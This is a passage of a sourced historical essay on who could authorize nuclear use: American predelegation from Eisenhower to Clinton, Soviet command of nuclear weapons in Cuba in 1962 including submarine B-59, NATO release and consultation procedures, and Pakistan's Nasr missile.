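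Nearly all of these limits were instructions, so they relied on commanders being willing to obey. Burr thinks Eisenhower had great confidence in the men he had chosen, but instructions could do little to stop a conscientious commander who had misunderstood what was happening.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the change of October 1968

Ten days after Kennedy took office, Bundy warned him about these "decisions-in-advance". Bundy wrote that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to Feaver and Geers, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had advance authority during the missile crisis to use nuclear weapons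 if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. The Soviet government also had to decide during that crisis how much authority to give commanders in Cuba.

By January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest." He feared a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent attack. Yet according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he recommended in March 1964 that Johnson approve updated instructions. Johnson approved them on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

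The briefing Johnson received that month shows some confusion about who came next after the president. In an aide's notes, the power passes from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara, but the country had no vice president in 1964, and by law the speaker of the House was next in line. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, thinks Johnson and his advisers assumed that the authority belonged to the president and the secretary of defense. That would have kept civilians in charge, but with an appointed official in place of an elected one. After Johnson's public denial during the 1964 campaign, Bundy urged him to make a further statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

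Johnson's advisers discussed Furtherance again on October 14, 1968, during a meeting mainly about Vietnam. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, proposed three changes. Under the existing orders, a full nuclear response would hit both the Soviet Union and China. The first change would let commanders respond against one country and on a limited scale, since the attack might be small or accidental. The second would have them answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones. The third, an administrative change, would split the instructions into two documents.

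Rostow called the change essential. "This was dangerous," he said, without elaborating, but Clifford had just described the danger. If a single Soviet missile had hit Washington by accident and killed the president, the commanders' orders would have called for an all-out attack on both the Soviet Union and China, even though China had done nothing. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have fired back with everything it had left. An officer, not a machine, would still have given the order, but that officer would have had no instructions for a smaller response, and the only person with authority to choose a different one would have been dead.

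China's inclusion on the list is odd, because Eisenhower's instructions to Strategic Air Command had referred to retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack." The most likely reason is that the first national plan for nuclear war, drawn up in 1960, called for striking the whole Soviet bloc and China together. General David Shoup, the commander of the Marine Corps, thought this unfair to China if it had stayed out of the war. A later version of the plan let the president hold back attacks on particular countries. Burr infers that the 1964 Furtherance instructions did not tell commanders to hold back such attacks if the president was gone.

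The Joint Chiefs supported all three changes and Johnson approved them the next day. Burr sees the rule on conventional attacks as a step toward a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The step was fairly small, because the rule governed only what commanders did without the president, and a living president could still order first use. Predelegation continued. In its new instructions, the Pentagon reminded commanders that the 1956 air-defense authority remained in effect, and it arranged for "personal authority" to pass to someone else if certain commanders were unavailable. Burr could not establish what a "limited response" would have involved, or why McNamara, who had long wanted more flexible war plans, had not made the change himself.

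### Conflicting evidence on what came later

Johnson's staff left the Furtherance papers for the incoming Nixon administration, and the documentary record after that is sparse. Feaver and Geers write that commanders held launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and that in 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the arrangements.

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a different chronology. Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, writes that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to senior commanders, who passed it on to officers usually of two-star rank. They included the general aboard Looking Glass, an airborne command post that Strategic Air Command kept flying around the clock. One of Blair's former superiors, who became the command's deputy head under Reagan,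 told Blair after retiring that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack at his own discretion. If Blair is right, the 1976 plan either failed or covered only part of the authority.

According to Blair, President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled back predelegation around 1993. Blair learned this from many senior generals, and Perry confirmed it. Knight-Boyle writes that presidents eventually eliminated predelegation entirely. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told her that the government had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits." She dates the end of the last formal authority to 1992, when the commander of North American air defense lost permission to use low-yield defensive weapons. She takes that date from Lewis and Tertrais, who take it from an earlier book by Blair, so her account relies partly on his.

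Burr wrote more cautiously in 2012 that it was "still not a matter of public record" whether predelegation survived in some form or whether plans to protect the line of succession had replaced it. Feaver and Geers said much the same in 2017. Burr was describing what the government had released, while Blair was reporting what officials had told him, so their accounts are compatible. Perry's confirmation is good evidence that a rollback took place in the 1990s, but it cannot show what later presidents did. They could have restored the authority in secret, which is how Eisenhower first granted it.

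There is only weak evidence that predelegation survived. When a government panel released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, the Pentagon's representative apparently objected to publishing the whole text because parts of it related to war plans then in effect. Those parts might concern targets or procedures rather than predelegation.

Restoring advance authorization would probably be easy. Blair writes that Clinton and Perry did not take back the launch codes the military already held, so a president might only have to give permission. He expects the question of restoring it to come up almost immediately if a president ever decided to wait until an attack had landed before responding.

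### The case for predelegation and the replies

Predelegation removes much of what an enemy could gain by killing the president. Blair thought that a few dozen well-aimed Soviet warheads could have crippled the American command system during the Cold War, even with most American nuclear weapons intact. If several generals in different places can order retaliation, killing the president does not prevent retaliation and removes the person best placed to stop the war.

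Advance authorization also makes it easier for the president to wait. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes how officers may press a president to order retaliation within minutes of a warning that could be false. Part of that pressure comes from the fear that nobody will be able to give the order later. A president who knows that someone else can give it has less reason to fire before the first warhead lands. He can also try to escape. A 1978 Pentagon advisory study, quoted by Feaver and Geers, found that a president in Washington could either command the forces until he died in the attack or try to escape, "but not both."

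Feaver and Geers think the alternatives to predelegation are worse in some ways. The legal line of succession is slow, and few of the politicians in it would know the war plans. Letting command pass automatically to the next military officer would be legally doubtful, and several people could believe they were in charge as communications failed and returned. With predelegation, the president sets the conditions and can take command again once back in contact. An automatic retaliation system would also work after the president's death, but no one would judge whether the attack was real.

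These arguments support retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack that has killed or isolated the president. Johnson was right to drop the part of Eisenhower's instructions that let a general answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. The arguments support that part much less, because the president could well be alive, with no missiles on their way to Washington.

Secrecy weakens the argument that advance authorization deters an attack, because an enemy who does not know that generals can retaliate may still think it worthwhile to kill the president. Eisenhower hid his instructions even from allies. The Soviets may have guessed that such instructions existed, since LeMay's successor, General Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Publishing more about the instructions would strengthen deterrence, but it would also help an enemy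 work out which commanders to kill along with the president.

The codes are a harder problem, because a commander who may have to act with all communications cut must hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers point out that he could therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. Blair writes that as a launch officer he would have had no way to tell whether the president had approved an order. The system then depends on the integrity of a few officers and of anyone else who can get at the codes.

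Even an honest commander may be wrong about whether the conditions have arisen, as McNamara feared. Feaver and Geers add that officers may want to use weapons before they lose them, while civilians might accept the loss to keep a war from spreading. Authority would also be difficult to hand back during a fast-moving war. A president who regained contact might find that the commander had already launched missiles.

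Many opponents of predelegation would rather ensure that a president or successor can survive and communicate. Edelman (2026), a former under secretary of defense, warns in *The Three-Body Problem* that new Chinese and Russian weapons have revived the danger of a strike on the American leadership. Edelman wants senior officials to rehearse the succession plans regularly and wants the government to fully fund new airborne command posts. This would keep the decision with civilians, and submarines at sea could wait weeks for it. But Blair believed in 2020 that the command network would still collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. If he was right, a surviving successor might have no way to reach the submarines.

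## Soviet nuclear authority in Cuba in 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear weapons to Cuba. He had to decide what General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander there, could do with them if American troops landed and Pliyev could not reach Moscow. Eisenhower had answered a similar question with predelegation, and his instructions were still in force. It is harder to establish whether Khrushchev did the same, because the main evidence that he did is an unsigned order and what officers remembered thirty years later.

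The crisis began on October 16, when President Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. On October 22 he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### The weapons and their safeguards

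By the National Security Archive's count, 36 warheads reached Cuba for the R-12, a missile that could hit American cities. Another 24, for the longer-range R-14, arrived by ship but stayed on board. The Soviet Union also sent 98 warheads for short-range weapons: 80 for FKR cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for IL-28 aircraft. A Soviet telegram of November 20 ordering the return of the short-range warheads lists the same figures.

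The Archive believes that officers in Cuba could not fire the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but that they "certainly had the capability" to fire the short-range ones. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, says that none of the nuclear weapons in Cuba had technical safeguards. The disagreement may be over what counts as a code. Nikolai Beloborodov, the officer in charge of the warheads, said in 1992 that his men could release them only after receiving special codes, which were separate from the orders sent to the missile crews. Such codes may only have shown that an order was genuine, and were not necessarily permissive action links.

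The main barrier to using the short-range weapons was therefore probably human. Beloborodov's men stored the warheads apart from the missiles, and Kramer points out that Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command to get around the rules.

### Signed orders, an unsigned draft and remembered permission

Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky and the chief of the General Staff, Matvei Zakharov, signed the main orders to Pliyev on September 8. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962) reserved for the Soviet government the decision on whether his forces went into combat. The long-range missiles were to fire on a signal from Moscow. A cruise missile regiment in eastern Cuba was to be ready to strike the American naval base at Guantanamo on a signal from the General Staff. The orders attached Luna rockets to three infantry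 regiments but gave no separate rule for firing them.

A second document with the same date would have let commanders in Cuba decide to use the short-range nuclear weapons if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow. According to Kramer, it also required that all other means of defense had proved insufficient. Malinovsky never signed it. The Archive thinks he probably favored the arrangement and Khrushchev had probably not approved it.

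General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, presented this draft at a conference in Havana in January 1992. He said that Malinovsky had given the commanders the same permission orally before they left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans later said the same. Kramer rejects this account and concludes that Pliyev had no independent authority to use nuclear weapons at any time during the crisis.

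The veterans' testimony is hard to dismiss, since a minister who did not want to sign such an order might still have given it orally. But the veterans testified decades later, and the draft may have influenced some of them. The written record fits Kramer's view better.

### How the orders changed between October 22 and 27

The Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on October 22 while Khrushchev waited for Kennedy's speech. Malinovsky doubted that an invasion was imminent and suspected that the speech was an election stunt. According to the notes in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No 60* (1962), the members considered an instruction under which Pliyev would at first use no atomic weapons, but could use the short-range ones against a landing. A summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) records that they put off authorizing this at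 Malinovsky's suggestion. The discussion suggests that they did not believe Pliyev already had permission, because they would then have had little reason to debate giving it to him.

That night Pliyev received the first of several short telegrams. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses both men's code names, Malinovsky ordered him to prepare to repel a landing with all Soviet and Cuban forces, except the weapons of General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the long-range missiles, and "all Beloborodov's cargo", meaning the nuclear warheads. The telegram contained no instructions for what Pliyev should do if he lost contact with Moscow. The next day Malinovsky told him to set up a two-way radio link and keep a receiver manned around the clock.

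On October 25 Khrushchev decided to send back the ship carrying the R-14 warheads and told the Presidium that the missile sites should be dismantled. But on the nights of October 26, 27 and 28, Soviet troops unloaded short-range warheads from the same ship because Moscow still planned to leave those weapons in Cuba.

On October 26, Pliyev asked Moscow for more authority over the nuclear weapons. The text of his telegram was not available, so Kramer reconstructed the request from Moscow's reply and later testimony. Pliyev apparently reported that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles and that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike. Pliyev asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him order the short-range missiles prepared for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both requests.

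The clearest order came at 4:30 p.m. on October 27, when Malinovsky told Pliyev, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. The ban covered missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft, and Pliyev was told to confirm receipt. The Archive treats the order as indirect evidence that commanders thought they had permission, since Moscow was worried enough to forbid nuclear use so firmly. But Pliyev's request the day before is enough to explain the worry, and the word "confirm" suggests that Malinovsky thought he was restating an existing rule.

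The order made no exception for a broken radio link. If Pliyev had ever had oral permission to use nuclear weapons when cut off from Moscow, the order revoked it. Unless he disobeyed, he would have had to let an invasion destroy his forces without using those weapons.

Officers in Cuba did exceed their orders that same day, though with conventional weapons. Pliyev had told his air defense officers not to fire without his explicit approval. When he fell ill and could not be reached, his deputies ordered an American U-2 spy plane shot down without it. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, thinks they believed they were acting in good faith, because they had been trained to expect that bombers usually follow reconnaissance planes. Several of Kennedy's advisers took the attack for a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

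### Submarine B-59

Malinovsky's ban did not mention torpedoes. Four diesel submarines had left their Arctic base on October 1, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, and headquarters had almost no way to contact them while they were submerged.

American ships and aircraft hunted one of the Soviet submarines, B-59, for days. On October 27 they dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal that it should surface. Washington had sent Moscow the signaling procedure a few days earlier, but Glaeser thinks it very unlikely that the captains received it. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, said the explosions felt like "sledgehammers on a metal barrel", according to conference material reposted by Daily Kos (2003). Men were fainting from the heat. Captain Valentin Savitsky had orders not to let himself be forced to the surface, but he had to come up because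 his batteries were nearly empty.

According to the same conference material, the submarine's orders allowed it to use the nuclear torpedo if the submarine was "hulled", meaning an attack had made a hole in the hull. Glaeser mentions damage to B-59 but no such hole. If that was the rule, Savitsky did not have permission to fire, although he could easily have believed that a war had started and the rule no longer mattered.

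The fullest reconstruction of what happened next, by the National Security Archive (2022), relies heavily on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. When B-59 surfaced that night, American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it, shone searchlights at it and fired cannon past it. Savitsky, who was in the conning tower, thought he was under attack. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. He saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

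Ketov was not on board. Orlov and two other officers who were aboard also said that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov witnessed it but never publicly confirmed that Savitsky gave the order. In his only known public account, from 1997 and quoted by the National Security Archive, he said that the searchlights had left the captain "physically" unable to give orders. He added that a captain in that position could have dived instinctively, believing that he was at war. He did not discuss the nuclear torpedo or his own part.

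Arkhipov's silence is weak evidence that there was no order. He was angry that the story had come out, and the submarine commanders had left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962. Savitsky probably gave some order about the torpedo, but accounts differ on whether he wanted it assembled, prepared or launched, so it is unclear how close he came to firing.

The popular version gives Arkhipov a more formal role. In The National Interest's *Exposed*, firing the torpedo normally required only two officers' approval, but Arkhipov's rank entitled him to a say, and by some accounts he argued with Savitsky before the submarine surfaced. In the Archive's version, he talked a frightened colleague out of a mistake after the submarine surfaced, and he would not have needed a veto to do that.

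None of these accounts describes a coded lock on the torpedo. Glaeser explains that the crews in effect gained the ability to fire when they left port, because their superiors could not count on reaching them later. Whatever the written rule, the officers aboard B-59 had the decision in their hands, and Khrushchev could not have intervened.

Kennedy and his advisers had discussed using practice depth charges during the crisis. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) shows that neither they nor the Navy crews forcing the submarines to surface knew about the nuclear torpedoes.

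### What an American invasion would have met

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb Cuba heavily and then invade as soon as possible. Their plan called for six days of air attacks, followed by landings of more than 90,000 troops, concentrated around Havana. According to Glaeser, invasion was also the default option for Kennedy's advisers if the blockade failed. The Pentagon estimated that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties, not counting any from nuclear weapons.

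American intelligence had not detected any nuclear warheads in Cuba, but planners assumed that the long-range missiles had them. They saw a Luna launcher in photographs as early as October 25 and knew it could fire nuclear rockets, but they discounted the possibility that it would. Analysts mistook the FKR cruise missiles for conventional coastal defense missiles. They never found the bunkers where the Soviets kept the warheads, so bombers could not have targeted them. The historian Michael Dobbs told The Moscow Times (2012) that Kennedy did not know there were 42,000 Soviet troops on the island.

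The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo Naval Base* (2008), citing Dobbs's research, describes cruise missiles with Hiroshima-sized warheads ready to destroy the base if the Americans invaded. But Beloborodov insisted that no warhead of any type left storage during the crisis, and Pliyev's deputy agreed. If they were right, the missiles near Guantanamo were not yet armed, and firing them would have taken longer and involved more people.

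The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* concludes that an invasion would "most likely" have led Soviet forces to use short-range nuclear weapons against Guantanamo and the landing beaches, and the National Security Archive agrees. That conclusion seems too confident given the order of October 27 and Kramer's finding that Khrushchev had no intention of using nuclear weapons even if he lost Cuba. But six days of bombing could have cut Pliyev's radio link and killed many of his men, and the surviving officers would have had working weapons. If any of them had fired, the United States would probably have fired back. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said thirty years later that nobody should believe American forces would have taken a nuclear attack without responding with nuclear weapons.

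### Taking authority back

Malinovsky could tighten Pliyev's orders within a day because the radio worked and Pliyev could acknowledge the message. An invasion would have put that link at risk just when Moscow most needed it. If a leader gives a commander advance permission to use nuclear weapons when communications fail, the leader cannot cancel that permission after they fail. A leader who has doubts has to withdraw it while the commander can still be reached. Moscow did this on October 27, if Pliyev had such permission at all.

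The 98 short-range warheads stayed in Cuba for another five weeks after Moscow withdrew permission to use them, and the United States lifted its blockade on November 20 without knowing about them. In early November Malinovsky told Pliyev to expect to keep them. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons, and Castro told his representative at the United Nations that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep."

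Mikoyan changed his mind about leaving the warheads in Cuba once he realized that Moscow could not control Castro, who had ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. On November 22, Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had probably made up, barred the Soviet Union from transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. The warheads left Cuba on December 1.

Kramer argues that the crisis made Soviet leaders much more determined to keep nuclear decisions in Moscow. They began fitting electronic locks to long-range missiles in the late 1960s and had them on short-range weapons by the early to mid-1970s. They also stationed nuclear warheads in Eastern Europe, but gave the allied governments there no say in using them.

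## Battlefield nuclear weapons in NATO and Pakistan

The United States told its NATO allies that it would consult them before using nuclear weapons in Europe, if there was time. In a war in Germany there might not have been, because the short-range weapons were close to the front, while the governments that had to decide or expected to be consulted were in Washington and more than a dozen other capitals. Pakistan has no alliance to consult, but since 2011 it has been testing a short-range nuclear missile for use against an invading army, which could also leave little time for a decision.

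### Weapons that cannot wait

Battlefield nuclear weapons are short-range weapons meant for use against enemy forces at or near the front. NATO's most common kind in the 1980s was the artillery shell. In *Facing Up to First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, 1986), Daniel Charles counted more than 1,500 of these shells in Europe, with a maximum range of about 12 miles.

A missile submarine can stay hidden for weeks while its government decides, but a gun with a 12-mile range has to stay near the enemy to be useful. Aircraft may destroy it or tanks may overrun it while the crew waits for an order. This is often called the "use or lose" problem. Even if the gun survives, the tanks its commander wanted to hit will have moved. The commander therefore has reason to ask early for permission to fire, or to want it in advance.

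Charles argued that NATO could have any two of three things: political control, safety from attack, and the freedom to use the weapons quickly in many different situations. Weapons hidden in a few places under radio silence would be safe and under political control, but a commander could hardly use them. If the weapons were ready and governments tracked their every movement, the radio traffic would probably reveal where the weapons were. If the weapons were safe and ready, commanders would make most of the decisions, and governments could do little more than approve them.

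Coded locks only partly solved this. All American warheads in Europe had permissive action links by then, and NATO headquarters officially said that units would get the codes at the last minute, along with the order to fire. Paul Bracken, a Yale scholar who had written a classified history of the locks, expected strong pressure to hand out the codes as soon as the warheads left storage, because matching codes to scattered warheads later would be difficult. His prediction about wartime does not prove that any such plan existed. If he was right, the locks would have stopped working as a political control just as the warheads moved closer to the enemy.

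### From the front line to the president and back

NATO never fully settled the path a request for nuclear weapons would follow, and officials described it in different ways. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Michaels's history based on declassified alliance records, lets readers follow the main steps as they stood in the 1970s and early 1980s.

A request would usually begin with a corps commander, whose staff prepared a package of strikes called a selective employment plan. The plan specified the weapons' yields, the area, the time period and the tactical situation, according to *Improving US Theater Nuclear Doctrine* (Sollinger, 1983), a critique by an American artillery officer. The corps could not make a formal NATO request itself. In the late 1960s, the lowest army headquarters that could was the army group, according to *SACEUR's Selective Release Procedures and Nuclear Policy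 Decisions* (Carne, 1968), an internal RAND paper. From there the request would go up to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, known as SACEUR.

General Bernard Rogers, who held that post, described the next steps to the Senate in 1982. He would first send an early notification to "get the political authorities thinking in terms of giving this permission." He would then send a warning, followed by the request itself, which would go simultaneously to NATO headquarters, the defense ministers of all member states, and the United States and Britain as the nuclear powers. NATO officers called the warnings Whiskey messages and the requests Romeo messages.

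The request would go to the Defence Planning Committee at NATO headquarters, where every member except France discussed military matters. Governments would instruct their ambassadors, and the secretary general would pass the governments' views to the nuclear powers. The US president, or the prime minister for British weapons, would then decide, and the answer would go back through SACEUR to the unit. The emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) included a chapter on such requests, with message formats and an example, but censors removed the chapter's text.

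Sollinger gives the most detailed estimate of how long it took to get approval and prepare to fire. American doctrine allowed 24 hours for the request to go up and the answer to return, including two hours at the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military advisers, and three with the president and the secretary of defense. Moving the weapons, warning friendly troops and calculating the firing data took another six hours, for a total of 30. The request passed through ten levels of command, four of which had to make a major decision. These were planning figures, and a real war could have been slower. After a 1975 exercise, American officials worried about how long the messages took just to reach the capitals.

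A 30-hour delay between request and firing could leave a howitzer overrun or its original target out of range. Suppose the howitzer can fire 12 miles and the leading enemy tanks are 10 miles away, advancing 15 miles a day, which is an assumed rate and not an especially fast one. If the gun stays where it is, the tanks reach it after 16 hours and are almost 9 miles past it by the time the crew is ready to fire. If the gun retreats as fast as the tanks advance, it survives, but the place where the tanks stood when the commander wrote his request is then almost 29 miles away, far out of range. The gun could stay put and fire before the tanks arrived only if they advanced less than 8 miles a day.

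A competent staff would aim at where it expected the enemy to be 30 hours later. But if it expected the enemy to advance 8 miles a day and the enemy advanced 15, the strike would miss the leading tanks by almost 9 miles, and the commander could not move it without new approval. Sollinger notes that even substituting one yield for another required new approval. Delay would matter much less for bridges, depots and other fixed targets. Warning messages could also let governments start deliberating before the request arrived.

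Sollinger wanted the president to approve a range of yields and a general area, ideally before the war began. Commanders could then keep their plans current and would need only permission to fire. He also wanted divisions and brigades to control some of the weapons. This would have saved many hours, but the president would have approved strikes before officers filled in the details.

Carne thought NATO was wrong to have commanders request nuclear use. After watching FALLEX 68, a NATO exercise, he concluded that the alliance had copied the procedure from requests for artillery and air support. That procedure works when a nearby headquarters is deciding how to allocate its guns. For nuclear weapons, it meant that each headquarters in turn judged whether the local situation was hopeless enough and whether the plan would contain the local threat. Staffs even received training in writing "good"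 requests. Political leaders ended up with an argument for a single option, based on one commander's difficulties. Carne wanted field commanders to report what was happening and what alternatives they saw, and senior commanders to appraise those alternatives instead of advocating one. His proposal would not have sped up the decision, but it would have reduced the pressure to grant a desperate commander's request.

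### A voice for the allies without a veto

In 1954 the Canadian foreign minister, Lester Pearson, suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation." That April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the allies that the United States would consult them unless doing so endangered the security that consultation was meant to protect. NATO military officials drafting a new strategy that year wanted the alliance's general alert to carry full authority to use nuclear weapons. The final text did not mention that authority.

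For years afterward, senior officers disagreed about who could authorize nuclear use. According to Michaels, the head of the West German armed forces believed in 1960 that SACEUR needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. Others thought American commanders had advance authority, and Eisenhower's secret instructions show that they were partly right. When asked in 1966 what he did with release requests during an exercise, General Lyman Lemnitzer, then SACEUR, said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

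A veto for every member would have let any one government stop the alliance from defending the others. The idea appealed because it would also have let a European government stop the United States from starting a nuclear war on that government's territory. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that five members decide by majority vote in wartime. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain and committed them to nuclear war, which neither would have accepted. Some governments did not want a say. In the 1950s Danish officials feared coming under strong pressure to oppose nuclear use if the public knew Denmark could influence the decision.

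In Athens in May 1962, the allies partly agreed on when they would consult before using nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, they accepted that there would be very little chance to consult. If it launched a large conventional attack, they expected to consult. The guidelines made nuclear use "subject to prior consultation" in the Council only for a smaller attack that conventional forces could not hold, the case that left the most time. In 1968 the allies added that "special weight" should go to the views of countries whose territory the weapons would be used on or from, and of countries supplying the warheads or the means of delivery.

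That summer Secretary General Manlio Brosio's staff sent members a questionnaire asking who would make the final decision and what part each NATO body would play. The United States deliberately did not answer. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Brosio in February 1969 that detailed procedures could paralyze the decision and tempt the Soviets to test the alliance. American officials also opposed a Canadian and British suggestion that the allies be able to veto nuclear use after the president had released the weapons. They argued that if NATO depended on one channel of consultation, an enemy could prevent a nuclear response by destroying that channel. In May 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador to NATO, said that consultation did not aim at "the development of a collective view."

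Michaels concludes that NATO kept the process vague to protect its unity in peacetime, at the risk of chaos in war. Vagueness also suited Washington because it kept the president free to act. West Germany had perhaps the hardest choice. It wanted a voice over weapons that would explode on its soil, but also a quick decision, because nuclear use after a long retreat would devastate the country's interior. Its officials saw advantages in leaving the decision to Washington, but even if that arrangement worked perfectly, West Germans would have had no vote in choosing the elected leader who controlled the weapons.

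### What the exercises left out

NATO began to practice nuclear consultation more seriously in the 1970s. In the WINTEX-75 exercise, SACEUR and his counterpart in the Atlantic sent warnings and release requests to the Defence Planning Committee. The Military Committee commented on these messages, the ambassadors discussed them, and the secretary general passed their views to the nuclear powers. In London, a mock cabinet reviewed the messages and sent instructions to the British ambassador.

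The exercises showed that a request for nuclear use could pass through the whole approval process, but they showed much less about what leaders would do with it, because few leaders took part. The West German ambassador complained in 1975 that his country had sent high-level players and others had not. An American review of WINTEX-77 found that players tended to "skip over the complicated procedures and weighty decisions" involved in taking 15 countries to war. No political authorities took part in ABLE ARCHER 83, which rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear operations. An officer playing a prime minister risks neither his country nor his reputation by saying yes, so an approval in one of these exercises is poor evidence of what a real government would have decided.

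### Deadlock or a decision without the allies

Many officers feared that consultation would make nuclear weapons useless. Governments would be asked to start a nuclear war within hours, and many had good reason to refuse. Charles thought there was only a slim chance they would agree. He expected countries such as Canada and Spain, which had no troops at the front but contained likely targets for retaliation, to refuse until every other option had failed.

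Some evidence for this comes from peacetime. In the spring of 1983 General Rogers reportedly asked NATO defense ministers to approve standing plans for moving warheads out of storage early in a crisis. Several ministers objected and the proposal was dropped. Rogers had asked only to plan a precaution, and a request to fire the weapons would surely have met more resistance. A host government could also obstruct the Americans without a formal veto. The new cruise missiles were supposed to leave their bases before launch, which required the cooperation of local authorities.

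Long consultation would also give the enemy time to strike first. Sollinger opens his study with an imaginary war in which the Soviets fire first while political leaders are still agonizing over SACEUR's request for nuclear weapons. In February 1983 the KGB told some of its station chiefs what NATO's nuclear consultations would involve and ordered them to look for preparations for an attack. If Soviet leaders had taken the consultations as a sign of a coming attack, they might have struck before the allies had decided.

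The smaller allies had equally good reason to fear that the United States would not consult them at all. The guidelines applied only if "time and circumstances" permitted, and a 1985 report to the Senate said that consultation was not mandatory. According to an American memorandum of May 1969, quoted by Michaels, SACEUR could discuss nuclear use informally with Washington without the other allies knowing, and the United States need not consult NATO even about a formal request until it had tentatively decided to approve it. In 1973 the United States signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to consult each other urgently if nuclear war threatened. It had shown the text to Britain beforehand but not to the alliance as a whole.

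The president could also bypass NATO and give SACEUR orders in his role as an American commander, but Charles describes practical limits. Acting alone, the United States could not have used the warheads assigned to allied troops, and allied officers could have disrupted air strikes because NATO ran its air operations jointly. Missiles launched from submarines or the United States would have been the easiest to fire secretly but the most likely to bring Soviet retaliation against American cities. An American strike meant to defend NATO could also have ended the alliance if the allies opposed it.

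The speed of the war probably determined which fear was better founded. After a sudden Soviet nuclear attack, the president would almost certainly have decided alone, as the allies had accepted in Athens. If NATO had been slowly losing a conventional war, deadlock seems more likely. Anyone who thought nuclear weapons could stop the Soviet advance would have seen that as a disaster. Charles, who thought first use would probably be suicidal, might have seen the delay as the most useful part of the procedure.

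### Pakistan's command system and the Nasr missile

Pakistan announced the creation of its National Command Authority in February 2000, and a 2010 law gave it a statutory basis. The prime minister chairs the authority, which includes senior ministers and the chiefs of the armed services. An army officer leads its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal from day to day. The similar American term, "National Command Authorities", meant only the president and the secretary of defense, or their alternates and successors.

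On paper, an elected civilian presides over nuclear decisions, but the army has ruled Pakistan for long periods and dominates its security policy even under civilian governments. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment created a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the recommendation of the army's chief. Central control in Pakistan may therefore mean control by a few generals at army headquarters. This is an inference from the army's political power, since no outsider knows how Pakistan would decide to use nuclear weapons.

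Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a truck-mounted missile, in April 2011. The military gave its range as 60 kilometers, or about 37 miles, and later as 70. Pakistan developed the missile in response to an Indian Army idea called Cold Start, in which armored forces would attack within days of a crisis and seize limited territory before Pakistan could fully mobilize. Pakistan wants India to believe that it might use nuclear weapons against even a small invasion. India's declared policy is to answer nuclear use against its forces anywhere with massive retaliation, so a decision to fire one Nasr at a tank column could lead to the destruction of Pakistani cities.

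Pakistani officials say the Nasr stays under the same central control as the rest of the arsenal, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan has delegated release authority to field commanders. Such assurances are not proof, because leaders can mislead the public about nuclear control, as President Johnson did in 1964.

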